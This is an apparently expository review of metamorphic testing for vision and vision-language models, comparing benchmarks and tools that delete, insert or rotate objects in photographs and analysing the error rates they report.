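MissingBench-Verified is the most demanding deletion test of current models. Luo and colleagues made its 452 edited copies from 175 photographs, removing 64% of the essential parts with a generative editor, Nano Banana 2, and the rest with a manual eraser. The set covers 387 different part names, so a model can't do well by handling only a few of them well.

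The question names the part and asks whether it is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. For an edited image, only "not visible" is correct, while either of the other two answers is correct for the paired original. A model receives each image separately.

Three people answered the same question without knowing which images had been edited. They were right on 97.6% of the edited images and all of the originals. The 97.6% slightly overstates human accuracy, because Luo and colleagues redid any edit in which at least two of the three people failed to notice that the object was missing.

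In October 2026 they asked the nine models the question. They also tried adding a short report, supposedly from an object detector, that the part had not been detected. In one version the report came before the question. In the other, the model answered first, then received its own answer back with the report and a request to reconsider. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the share of a model's initial wrong answers that stayed wrong after it received the report.

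| Model | Originals correct | Absence recognised | Report before the question | Report after an answer | Errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 84.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
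| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8 | 46.2 | 56.9 | 61.9 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 75.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 42.7 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 70.5 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 73.7 |

The scores on the originals are weak evidence that a model uses the image, because a model that relied only on expectation and always answered "clearly visible" would get every original right. It would also get every edited image wrong. The actual scores on the edited images are above zero, so the pixels do influence the answers.

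However, the models' errors seem to reflect what such images usually contain. Every model wrongly chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see", which should be a common wrong answer if the models were only struggling with small details. MiMo v2.6 Pro chose "clearly visible" on 57.1% of the edited images and "hard to see" on 3.3%. The models also tended to fail on the same images, and all nine failed to notice that the object was missing in 73 of them. If each model had been right half the time independently of the others, all nine would have failed together on about one image.

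Naming the part in the question might itself suggest that the part exists. To test this, Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The models listed the part for 86–90% of the original images and for 20–49% of the edited images, from which it had been removed. This is stronger evidence than the main test that the models rely on expectation, because the question did not name the part. Wording still has some effect. With the standard prompt, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognised the absence in 29% of the edited images. This rose to 46% when the prompt called it a careful inspector and told it to think step by step, but the model also wrongly reported more parts as missing.

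The detector report helped every model, and helped more when it came after an answer, though the request to reconsider may explain that difference as much as the timing does. Between 44% and 85% of the initial errors remained after the models were correctly told that the part had not been found. Real detectors often miss parts, so a model can have good reason to keep its answer. YOLOE, one of the detectors Luo and colleagues tried, found only 17% of the parts in the original images at its usual setting. Luo and colleagues never paired a false report with an original image, so it isn't clear whether the models that changed their answers re-examined the image or just relied on the report.

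The same error occurs in models that don't write text. Another detector, OWLv2, still reported the missing part on 74% of the edited images, compared with 86% of the originals. An internal signal in Qwen3-VL-8B separated edited images from originals better than the model's answers did, but it may have responded to traces of the editing.

### Earlier tests with whole objects

ROME showed in 2023 that deleting objects could expose many errors in captions. Yu and colleagues tested Microsoft's captioning service and four research models, and their program reported 10,242 suspicious pairs of captions. Manual checks confirmed an error in 9,121 of them. In one photograph of four vases in a stone window, deleting one vase changed "vases" to "balls" in the caption. Poor inpainting caused 19% of the false alarms, or about 2% of all reports. The language software that compared the captions caused more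 false alarms than inpainting did, for example by mistaking the plural "sheep" for a singular.

These results provide little evidence about the role of expectation. Wrong names made up 41% of the caption errors, omissions 34% and wrong numbers 23%. A wrong name, such as calling a vase a ball, can simply be a recognition error. A pair also counted as an error if either caption was wrong, so some of the mistakes were present before the deletion.

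BEAF isolates expectation better because it compares a model's answers to the same question before and after the edit. Moon and colleagues made 1,727 edited images from 500 photographs and asked "Is there a ...?" about objects they had deleted and objects they had left alone. For a deleted object, a model can be right both times, be wrong both times, answer "yes" twice or answer "no" twice. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was right both times in 24.3% of cases and answered "yes" twice in 72.0%. The best of the six models, Shikra, was right both times in 52.7%. Leftover traces of the deleted objects are unlikely to explain such high error rates, since people had cleaned up the images.

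For objects the edit had not touched, the models switched between right and wrong in only 5–7% of cases. A test that excludes the deleted class from the comparison, as DistroFair does, would have produced only this small figure, not the large one.

Part of the problem may come from CLIP, which many vision-language models use to process the image before the language model receives it. Moon and colleagues measured how well CLIP matched the relevant region of each picture with the name of the object, and the score fell only from 53.7 to 47.9 after the deletion. The surroundings of an object, such as a traffic light, may be enough for CLIP to match the region with the object's name.

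### Deletions in front of a driving model

The models tested in BEAF are now old, and there is some evidence that newer ones do better with whole objects. Manalu and colleagues tested vision-language-action models for driving, which take camera images, write a short explanation of what the car should do, and then output a trajectory. For three of these models, they identified objects that appeared as reasons in the explanations, such as a stopped truck, deleted them from the footage and ran the models again. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. None of the new explanations treated the deleted object as still present.

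This looks very different from the missing spouts and handlebars, partly because a whole object is harder to predict from its surroundings than a part is. The driving models also weren't asked about the truck, and leaving it out of an explanation is easier than stating that it isn't there.

The trajectories did not always match the explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation was first that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the deletion, the explanation changed to a move left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same. A tester who read only the explanation would therefore pass a model whose driving had not responded to the deletion. The mismatch also occurred in unedited scenes. When Alpamayo-1.5's explanation included a move left or right, its trajectory went that way in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than a coin toss, compared with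 66 of 74 for AutoVLA on the same dataset.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured the trajectory directly. They took 210 street scenes and deleted the detected objects one at a time, which produced 3,062 edited images. The model, Alpamayo 1, outputs several possible trajectories, so they averaged these for each image. If p_t is the average position at time t for the original image and q_t the average position for the edited one, the deviation over T time steps is

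AD = (1/T) Σ ‖q_t − p_t‖,

the mean distance between the two paths.

Some of the results make sense for a model that uses what is in the image. Deleting a red traffic light moved the path by an average of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, although the software could identify the colour of only 22% of the lights. Cars were the most influential objects in 37% of the scenes and people in 23%, although in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket.

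The ranking of objects may be unreliable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds, fewer than 6% of the objects kept their exact rank. They had also blanked out every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, which is an unusual input for this model even before any deletion. Deleting larger objects moved the path more, but it also meant repainting more of the picture. In 49% of the deletions, the model's best trajectory moved closer to the human driver's, so a large deviation does not mean that the model drove worse. A tester using this measure should also run the unedited image several times to see how far the path moves when nothing has changed.

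## Inserting objects

To insert an object, a tester must choose the object, its size, its position and how to blend it into the photograph. Insertion leaves no hole to fill, unlike deletion, but a bad choice can still cause a false alarm. For example, if an inserted dog is taller than the car beside it or blocks a traffic light, a change in the model's answer is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

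### What to insert

MetaOD, the program that Wang published in 2019, takes its objects from other photographs. YOLACT, a fast segmentation network, outlined the objects in 1,000 MS-COCO images, and MetaOD cut out 5,843 objects in 79 classes. Many of the cut-outs were poor, because some were too small to show any detail and others were fragments of partly hidden objects. MetaOD therefore sorts the cut-outs in each class by size and discards the smallest 90%. This method is crude, since large cut-outs can also be fragments, but there are thousands to choose from, so losing some good ones matters little.

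For each photograph, MetaOD then picks the cut-out that looks most like the objects already there. It compares images by their *average hash*, a short code made by shrinking an image to a small grid of grey cells and writing 1 for each cell brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. If a photograph contains three birds, the program averages their codes and picks the stored bird whose code differs from that average in the fewest places. It does the same for every other class in the photograph. Wang found that the chosen objects usually matched the background in texture and resolution, but concedes that the hash compares pixels and ignores meaning.

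MetaOD inserts only objects of classes already present in the image, so it can add another car to a street scene with cars but no dogs, but it can't add a dog. Rajan and colleagues used DistroFair to insert people, cars, motorcycles, trucks, birds, cats and dogs, whether or not the photograph already contained any.

A third approach comes from *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. In the *semantic image fuzzing* of Woodlief and colleagues, every mutation has a *precondition* that the labels of the seed image must satisfy. For example, a car can be added only if the labels include a road. The inserted objects are real cars and pedestrians that people had already outlined in the Cityscapes street photographs. Woodlief and colleagues excluded partly hidden objects, vehicles less than 100 pixels long on their longest side,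 and pedestrians less than 50. They also wanted to add crashed cars, which they expected to be harder to recognise, but could not because Cityscapes has no label for them.

### How large to make it

MetaOD resizes each object it inserts to the average size of the objects of the same class already in the photograph. If the photograph contains two cars, one 60 pixels tall and the other 120, the new car will be 90 pixels tall wherever MetaOD places it.

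DistroFair takes perspective into account. It starts from a list of typical heights relative to a car, which Rajan and colleagues drew up once and reused for every photograph. It then measures objects at different distances and works out how tall a car would be in each place. Suppose a person 72 pixels tall stands at row 300 of the image, counting from the top. If people are 1.2 times as tall as cars, a car there would be 60 pixels tall. Suppose also that a real car at row 400 is 120 pixels tall. The height of a car then grows by 60 pixels over 100 rows, or 0.6 pixels per row, so at row y it is

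h(y) = 60 + 0.6 (y − 300).

A car inserted at row 350 should be 90 pixels tall, so a dog 0.4 times as tall as a car should be 36 pixels tall there.

A linear formula is correct for flat ground and a level camera, because an object's height in pixels is then proportional to how far its base lies below the horizon. In this example the height reaches zero at row 200, which is where the horizon should be. If the formula puts the horizon in the middle of the road, one of the measurements is wrong, perhaps because the person was a child or the car was partly hidden. MetaOD's 90-pixel car would be the correct height only at row 350. It would be 50% too tall at row 300 and 25% too short at row 400.

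Woodlief and colleagues paste the object without resizing it, at the same pixel coordinates as in the photograph it came from. This works if the two photographs were taken with similar cameras and have the same *vanishing point*, the point where parallel lines such as the edges of a road appear to meet. Exact matches are very rare, so the program divides each image into quarters and accepts any pair whose vanishing points fall in the same quarter. Two points in the same quarter of a large photograph can still be hundreds of pixels apart, and some of the added cars came out much too small for their surroundings.

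### Where to put it

Wang tested two ways of choosing where to insert an object by adding a bird to 50 photographs and running eight detectors on the results. Random placement put the bird anywhere that did not overlap an existing object. Guided placement also avoided overlap, but kept the bird close to an object that the program had picked at random. Guided placement exposed 2,529 errors and random placement 1,454. Guided placement exposed more errors in every detector, ranging from 26% more for Google's service to about two and a half times as many for one of the research models.

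Guided placement leaves much of the photograph unused, so MetaOD adds a search to make the failing images more varied. The search moves the inserted object towards the *centroid*, the average position of the existing objects. It resembles *delta debugging*, a technique for shrinking a failing input step by step while the failure persists. Suppose a new car causes a failure 400 pixels from the centroid. The program first tries the centroid. If the failure disappears there, it tries 200 pixels, and if the failure returns, it tries 100. It stops when the steps become too small, and it never allows an overlap. Of the objects that could move at all without losing the failure, about 22% reached the centroid.

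Neither step prevents a car from being placed in the sky. DistroFair checks for this by labelling every pixel in the photograph and accepting a position only if the pixels under the bottom of the object belong to road, pavement or dirt. It adds the farthest objects first, so that a distant car never covers a nearer one.

DistroFair skips photographs without enough room for the new objects, and it seems to do so often. Rajan and colleagues tried five times to insert each of the seven classes into each photograph. For 300 MS-COCO photographs, that is 10,500 attempts per service, but DistroFair produced only 6,027 images for Google's service and 4,583 for Amazon's. It completed 64–82% of the attempts on the Bremen photographs. The missing tests are probably concentrated in photographs of crowded streets, which already contain the most objects to detect.

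Testers also disagree about whether an inserted object may overlap the objects already in the image. MetaOD forbids overlap so that the detector should still report every original object. Woodlief and colleagues allow it, since two objects can overlap in a photograph without touching in the street, and a ban would rule out many interesting scenes, such as a car passing in front of a bus. But their program has no information about how far away objects are, and in one image it put a car on top of a person walking a dog.

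### How to blend it in

A pasted object keeps the lighting of the photograph it came from. MetaOD does not correct for this, and Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that DistroFair's insertions may not match the lighting of the scene. People who rated the realism of DistroFair's images scored insertions lower than deletions and rotations.

Woodlief and colleagues keep the object's original colours and reject it if its median brightness differs from that of the area it will cover by more than about 2% of the full scale. This prevents most sunlit cars from being placed in shade. But the test compares a car with a road, so a white car on dark asphalt fails even when both are in the same sunlight, while a grey car from a cloudy day may pass. The program adds no shadows because it has no information about where the sun was.

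A diffusion model can paint an object and its shading directly into a photograph. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* describes two ways of doing this. In one, the researchers marked an oval where a real object had been and prompted the model to fill it with a "hybrid" of up to four random dictionary words. In the other, they replaced an object on the road with an item from a ChatGPT-generated list of things unusual in a street, mostly animals and household items. The new objects looked unnaturally sharp in early trials, and giving the model only a 512 by 512 pixel square around the object made them smoother.

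The disadvantage is that the tester no longer knows exactly what is in the picture. The model sometimes altered only the background instead of adding an object, or removed an object that should have stayed, so the researchers inspected the images and discarded the failures. Editors such as CrimEdit, which are trained on paired photographs with and without an object, should have an advantage because the photograph with the object also shows its real shadow.

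### Changing the label along with the image

Cityscapes has a label for every pixel, such as "road", "car" or "person". When Woodlief and colleagues paste a car into a photograph, they also change the labels of the pixels it covers to "car". Let x be the seed image, y its label, a the edit to the image and b the matching edit to the label. A model f passes if

f(a(x)) ≈ b(y).

The test compares the model's output with an edited human label, whereas MetaOD compares it with the model's own earlier output. An edited label can reveal that the model missed the new car, which MetaOD is designed to ignore, or that it made the same mistake on both images. The disadvantage is that the seed image needs a human label.

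Woodlief and colleagues generated 150,000 images: 50,000 by adding a car, 50,000 by adding a person and 50,000 by changing the colour of a car. They ran five of the best street-labelling systems that had public code on every image, making 750,000 tests, and counted an inconsistency whenever a system's share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. They found 1,210 inconsistencies, about 0.16% of the tests, in 884 of the images.

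The rate is low partly because of the threshold. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall covers roughly 0.05% of a two-megapixel photograph, so a system could miss that person and still pass. The authors reviewed the more serious cases, in which the score fell by at least five points, and judged that for most systems about half or more were false alarms. Still, each system had over 100 inconsistencies, and the two that ranked highest on the Cityscapes benchmark had the most.

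Adding a car caused 877 of the inconsistencies, adding a person 280 and changing a car's colour only 53. A new colour alters as many pixels as a new car of the same size, so the number of altered pixels can't explain the difference. Much of the difference may come from what the new car hides. In all three failures that Woodlief and colleagues illustrate, the added object partly covers a large vehicle. In the worst failure, an added car stands in front of a truck, and the system labels parts of the truck as a building.

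### Cameras and lidar together

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. A car pasted into only the photograph would be missing from the point cloud, a mismatch no real scene could produce. The tester therefore has to add the car to both, but a cut-out is flat, so the tester can't turn it to match the car in the point cloud.

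Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, insert three-dimensional models of cars instead. Their program, MultiTest, finds the lidar points that belong to the road and builds a surface from them. It picks a position and heading on that surface, and rejects the position if the box around the new car would contain any existing points. With the car in place, a graphics program renders it as the real camera would have seen it, and a simulated lidar fires rays at it and records where they land. A neural network adjusts the car's colours to suit the photograph.

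MultiTest has the distance to everything in the scene, so it can make the new car cover only what lies behind it and delete the lidar points that the car would have blocked. If the car hides more than 90% of an existing object, the test no longer requires the system to find that object.

MultiTest also searches for scenes that cause serious errors. It scores each scene by

F = 0.5 F_missed + 0.25 F_false + 0.25 F_box,

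where F_missed covers objects that the system fails to find, F_false covers reports of objects that aren't there, and F_box covers badly placed boxes. Nearby errors count for more. An object missed at distance d adds 1 − d/d_max to F_missed, where d_max is the range of the lidar. With a range of 100 metres, a car missed at 20 metres adds 0.8 and one missed at 80 metres adds 0.2. The program tries up to five positions for each car and keeps the car only if the score rises. It then tries to add another, up to three in all.

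Gao and colleagues tested three systems that combine camera and lidar, one that uses only the camera and one that uses only lidar. They measured *average precision*, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects a system finds and how many of its reports are right. When MultiTest inserted cars without the search, average precision fell by 9 points for boxes in three dimensions and 11 points for boxes in the image. With the search, it fell by 23 and 18 points. The drops without the search better indicate how often an extra car causes problems, because the search keeps only scenes that make the system do worse. Even those drops may be too high, since the systems also had to find the inserted car, and a rendered car may be harder to recognise than a real one.

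MetaOD's images lowered the scores by less than one point in the same comparison. However, it added only one car per image, so better rendering doesn't explain the whole difference. Adding several cars is harder. MultiTest found a harmful position for a single car in 70–92% of the scenes, depending on the system, but did so for six cars in only 12–30%.

### What the earlier tests found

In his main 2019 experiment, Wang used MetaOD to test four commercial services and four research models with 500 background photographs. A failure was any change in the detections of the original objects, apart from small shifts in the position of the boxes. There were 38,345 failures in 292,206 images, or 13.1%, and the rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. Wang checked about 800 of the images by hand and found that every failure was a missed object or a detection of something that wasn't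 there, never a wrong label.

The 13.1% is somewhat inflated because it includes 9,386 images in which MetaOD had moved the object towards the centroid and the failure had persisted, but leaves out the moves that made the failure disappear. The other 282,820 images are the ten that MetaOD made for every object a detector had found. Of these, 28,959 were failures, or 10.2%.

When DistroFair inserted objects into photographs in 2023, the error rates varied widely between services. The rates count errors in the classes that each service handled worse than average, judged against a reference list of each photograph's contents. On MS-COCO photographs, 49% of insertions exposed such an error in Microsoft's service, 21% in Google's and 16% in Amazon's. On the Bremen photographs, the rates were 36%, 4% and 2%. Amazon's 2% is misleading, because its service reported extra objects in 55% of the Bremen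 images when Rajan and colleagues compared its answers before and after the edit. Most of the extra objects were probably real ones that the service had missed before the edit.

Rajan and colleagues also compared insertions that stayed within the range of the reference photographs with insertions that exceeded it. Exclusion errors rose from 5.4% of images to 12.5%. Nearly all of the increase came from Google's service, where the rate rose from 2.2% to 17.4%, while Microsoft's stayed at about 15%. The comparison can't show whether Google's service performs worse on unfamiliar scenes, because exceeding the range requires more new objects, which also hide more of the street.

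Images that cause a detector to fail can also be used to train it. Wang took a small detector trained on 900 driving photographs and continued its training on three different sets of images. He tested the results on 100 real photographs using *mean average precision* (mAP), which is average precision averaged over the classes. The detector scored 9.3 with the original photographs alone, 10.5 with 900 additional images that had caused failures, and 8.6 with 900 additional MetaOD images chosen without regard to failure. The labels may have lowered both scores with added images, because Wang reused the labels of the background photographs and the training therefore treated every inserted object as if it were not there.

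Gao and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 69 to 86 points of average precision across their five systems, but they measured it on other scenes that MultiTest generated with rendered cars from the same collection. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the systems learning what those cars look like. Wang's smaller gain is more relevant to real streets, although 100 photographs are too few to measure it precisely.

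### Why a new object disturbs the others

The simplest cause is occlusion. By a loose standard, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that detections changed at 20.6% of all positions in their 29 photographs. The rate was 6.7% at positions where the pasted object covered no more than a fifth of any original object, and 4.5% where it covered no original object. Most of the changes therefore came from occlusion, and some of those are excusable.

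Another cause is competition between candidate boxes. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes and then removes some by *non-maximum suppression*. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards any box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppose three cars in a row, A, B and C, have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the box for B overlaps both of the others heavily. The detector keeps A, discards B and then keeps C, so it reports two cars. If a dog is then pasted over part of A and lowers A's score to 0.6, B has the highest score. The detector keeps B and discards A and C, so it no longer reports C even though the dog is nowhere near it. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such interactions explain some of the changes they saw far from the pasted object.

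The third cause is context, because a detector's label for an object also depends on pixels that don't belong to the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues show a partly visible cat that a detector labelled a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog". Surrounding pixels both inside and outside the box therefore affected the label, which fits Wang's finding that an inserted bird harms detection more when it is close to an existing object.

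Context can also mean learned associations, such as expecting a person near a keyboard. Unfamiliar combinations, such as an elephant in a living room, might explain some of a detector's errors but can't explain all of them, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar errors after copying an object to another place in the same photograph. In one of those images, the detector labelled a cow's foot as a remote control when it was near a television. The effect extends beyond object detection, as moving a pasted keyboard changed how Google's service read a sign on the far side of the picture.

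People can also find an out-of-place object confusing and take longer to recognise it. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reports the researchers' guess that people notice when a scene is confusing and look again, which the detectors could not do.

MetaOD never lets an inserted object overlap an existing one, so its 10% failure rate can't come from occlusion. The remaining possible causes are context, the unnatural edges of the pasted object and competition between boxes, and we can't tell from the failure rate alone which of them are responsible.

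### Unusual objects and newer models

The street-scene study from 2025 tested *open-vocabulary* detectors, which look for whatever a written prompt describes. The table shows how often Grounding DINO, one of the strongest, missed the object on the road. The real objects appear in 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with toys, animals and other small obstacles. The generated objects are the "hybrids" of random words and appear in 3,539 images made from the same photographs.

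| Prompt | Real objects missed (%) | Generated objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| object | 14 | 16 |
| object, animal, person | 7 | 16 |
| object on the street | 9 | 26 |
| obstacle on the street | 34 | 38 |
| something on the street | 44 | 54 |

The prompt's wording mattered more than whether the object was real. Changing "object" to "obstacle on the street" more than doubled the misses in both columns. A tester who tries only one prompt could therefore blame the model for misses caused by a badly chosen phrase. The test was also lenient, because it counted a detection even if the model's confidence was only 0.1.

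The researchers inserted 20 different generated objects into each scene and repeated this with four versions of the editing settings. The same few scenes produced misses nearly every time, while most scenes produced none. Testers of these detectors would therefore probably learn more by varying the scene than by varying the inserted object.

That advice may not apply to vision-language models that answer questions. Their errors on missing parts suggest that they rely heavily on what a scene usually contains, so an out-of-place object could be harder for them than for a detector. SABRE tests this with a toaster in a laboratory, but the toaster replaces the microscope, so the edit combines a deletion with an insertion. A cleaner test would add the toaster beside the microscope in one copy of the image and a second microscope in the same place in another, then ask the same questions about both.

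## Rotating objects

Testers use the word "rotation" for three operations. *Image rotation* turns the whole photograph. *Flat rotation* cuts out one object and turns it within the image plane. *3D rotation* turns the object in space, bringing hidden sides into view. These operations need different tools and produce different scenes, and a model can perform well on one and fail on another.

### Three kinds of rotation

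Rotating the whole image is easiest, since it needs neither a mask nor inpainting. The result looks like a photo from a tilted camera or a document scanned upside down. The scene itself stays the same, so cars still stand on the road even if the road now runs up the side of the picture.

Flat rotation turns one object within the image plane and leaves the background level. The effect depends on the camera's position. In a photo of a car taken from behind, a quarter turn lays the car on its side and a half turn puts it on its roof. In a photo taken from the side, a quarter turn stands the car on its bumper. Flat rotation cannot turn a side view of a car into a rear view.

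The reason is that a flat rotation leaves every part of the object at the same distance from the camera. Measure each point on the car from the car's centre, with x to the right, y upwards and z away from the camera. A flat rotation by an angle θ gives

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ,

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ,

z′ = z.

Since z doesn't change, the surfaces that faced the camera still face it. (This is exact for an object in the middle of the picture and nearly exact for a distant object elsewhere.) Turning the car about its vertical axis by an angle φ instead gives

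x′ = x cos φ + z sin φ,

y′ = y,

z′ = z cos φ − x sin φ.

After a quarter turn, x′ = z, so each point's new horizontal position is its old depth. A single photograph doesn't record depth, and it has no pixels for the far side of the car.

Rotating an object in 3D requires information from outside the photograph, such as a 3D model of the object or pictures of it from every side. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a method that could do this in a real scene. They took photographs from the internet, replaced the object with matching background in Photoshop, and rendered a 3D model in its place. They matched the original pose to check how realistic their models looked, but a tester could render any other pose in the same way. Because the rendered object differs from the one in the photograph, the tester should compare two renderings rather than a rendering and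 the original photograph.

Many studies move the camera instead of rotating the object. Both methods show the same sides of an object on its own, but they are different tests in a street scene, where moving the camera also changes the view of the road and everything on it.

### How DistroFair rotates an object

Rajan and colleagues use flat rotation in DistroFair, which picks an object that no other object covers, cuts it out and fills the hole by inpainting. It then turns the cutout by a random angle and pastes it back at the same size. DistroFair rotates people, cars, motorcycles and trucks. Each image takes about 10 seconds, compared with about 7 for a deletion or an insertion, because rotation requires both inpainting and pasting.

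Rotation requires an uncovered object, which rules out many tests. DistroFair could delete a class from an MS-COCO photograph in 572 class-photograph combinations, but it produced only 285 rotations per run on the same photographs. On the Bremen photographs, it produced 500 rotations and 620 deletions. Crowded scenes are probably missing from the rotation tests most often, as they are from the insertion tests.

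A turned object can also end up in the wrong place. A cut-out w pixels wide and h pixels tall, roughly rectangular and turned about its centre, takes up a height of

w |sin θ| + h |cos θ|.

A standing person 40 pixels wide and 120 tall is only 40 pixels tall after a quarter turn, and floats 40 pixels above the pavement. A car photographed from the side, 200 pixels wide and 70 tall, sinks 65 pixels into the road. To keep the object on the ground, the tester has to move it down by

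(h − w |sin θ| − h |cos θ|) / 2,

or up if the result is negative. Rajan and colleagues describe a check for ground contact when they insert objects, but not when they rotate them. The turned object also keeps its old shading, so a car on its roof looks as if the light came from below.

DistroFair rotated a person in one street photograph, and this changed which other objects Google's service detected. Before the rotation, the service found two of the 12 cars and two of the six traffic lights. Afterwards, it found three cars, one traffic light and a building it had not reported before. Across all services and photographs, 17% of rotations exposed an error in a class that the service handled worse than average, compared with 21% of insertions and 32% of deletions. This order is unsurprising, since a rotation disturbs a single object while a deletion removes the whole class.

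DistroFair ignores the edited class, so none of these figures measures whether a service still recognised the rotated person, which is the main thing a rotation should test.

### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn and colleagues had tested this in 2018 with 3D rotation. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, 20 of vehicles and 10 of street objects such as a traffic light. To check that the models looked real enough, they rendered each from 36 ordinary views. Inception-v3, a leading classifier at the time, named 83% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs from ImageNet.

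They then placed each object against a plain background, choosing its three angles of rotation, its position and its distance from the camera at random. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in 3.09% of poses. Its wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 labels it could give.

The 3% figure overstates the effect of rotation because many of the random poses also placed the object far away, where it looked small. Most of the classifier's correct answers were on close views. People would presumably fail to recognize the object in some of the poses too, and some poses, such as a fire truck hanging nose-down in the air, would not occur on the road.

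A second experiment isolates rotation better. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues started from 100 poses that the classifier had classified correctly and changed one quantity at a time to 100 random values. The table gives the median share of changes that caused an error and the smallest change that caused one.

| What changed | Errors (%) | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
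| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69 | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83 | 8.0° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81 | 9.2° |

Yaw did the least harm, which is consistent with the classifier having learned from photographs of upright vehicles. The 8° figure is the smallest harmful change among 100 random ones, and many of the starting poses were already unusual, so it doesn't mean that any 8° tilt confuses the classifier.

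The errors also seemed to carry over to other models. Alcorn and colleagues tested AlexNet, an older classifier, on poses that Inception-v3 had misjudged with high confidence, and it got 99.9% of them wrong. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong, so the selected poses were barely harder for it. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. It failed on 75.5% of the poses of the 13 objects it had learned to detect.

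Training AlexNet on images of objects in strange poses helped mainly with those same objects. Its error rate on them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven unseen objects from the same classes it fell only to 89.2%. A tester who retrains a model on rotated cars should therefore check it on cars that were not used in training.

### Viewpoints and newer recognition models

Later models learned from far more images, and some learned without labels, but unusual views still cause errors. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) rendered 3D objects from five camera positions in the video game engine Unreal Engine 5. The table shows how often three models gave the exact ImageNet label. DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L learned from unlabelled images, while ResNet-50 is an older classifier trained on labelled ones.

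| Camera position | DINOv2-L (%) | DINOv3-L (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 43.8 | 44.4 | 18.6 |
| Left | 37.5 | 43.1 | 9.4 |
| Right | 35.6 | 45.0 | 8.1 |
| Back | 28.1 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| Above | 18.1 | 21.9 | 1.9 |

Accuracy was low even on the front views. ResNet-50 labels about 77% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so the rendering itself must lower its accuracy, and only the differences between rows are good evidence about viewpoint. Each figure is based on 160 images, so gaps of a few points are unreliable, but the drop from front to above is much larger. From above, DINOv3-L kept about half of its front-view accuracy and ResNet-50 a tenth. Camera position affected DINOv2-L more than any other factor in the test. Its accuracy varied by 26 points between camera positions, 21 between surface materials, 8 between backgrounds and 4 between colours of light. None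 of the five positions shows an object's underside, which is often visible when a car has overturned.

An unusual view can be hard for two reasons. The model may have seen few examples of it, or the view may hide the object's shape from anyone. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, separated the two for nine models. They used 8,200 household products, each pictured from 72 directions 5° apart, and looked for views where a small turn greatly changed a model's internal description. If f(v) is the description of view v, N the set of neighbouring views and d the distance between two descriptions, the instability of v is

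(1/|N|) Σ d(f(v), f(u)), summed over every u in N.

They labelled the top 3% of views unstable and sorted these into two groups. *Accidental* views hide the object's shape, as when a painting is seen from its edge. They called the rest out-of-distribution. CLIP's top five predictions included the right product category for 69% of stable views, 43% of out-of-distribution views and 3% of accidental ones. The sorting matched a person's judgement of which views were accidental 78% of the time on average.

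A tester should exclude accidental views, such as a painting seen edge-on, because failing on them doesn't indicate a flaw in the model. Failures on out-of-distribution views are real errors. For example, LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, described a mattress as a computer, apparently because it resembled a closed laptop from that angle.

The nine models had few out-of-distribution views in common. For a pair of models, the views that were out-of-distribution for both made up on average 12% of those that were out-of-distribution for either. The same overlap was 52% for accidental views. Difficult angles found with one model are therefore a poor test of another, and the tester has to search again for each new model.

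### Can a model tell how far an object has turned?

A vision-language model can recognise a car in any pose without being able to describe that pose. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) introduces OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests this ability with photographs of 73 products on a turntable. The objects turn only about their vertical axis, and the turntable records the true angle. The table gives results for 12 models, for GPT-5.4 (the best of them overall) and for people.

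| Task | Guessing (%) | Average model (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 50 | 87.8 | 97.9 | 100 |
| By less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 33 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| By a small, medium or large angle? | 33 | 40.5 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| By which of nine angles? | 11 | 21.7 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Which picture shows a named side? | 33 | 54.4 | 75.9 | 100 |
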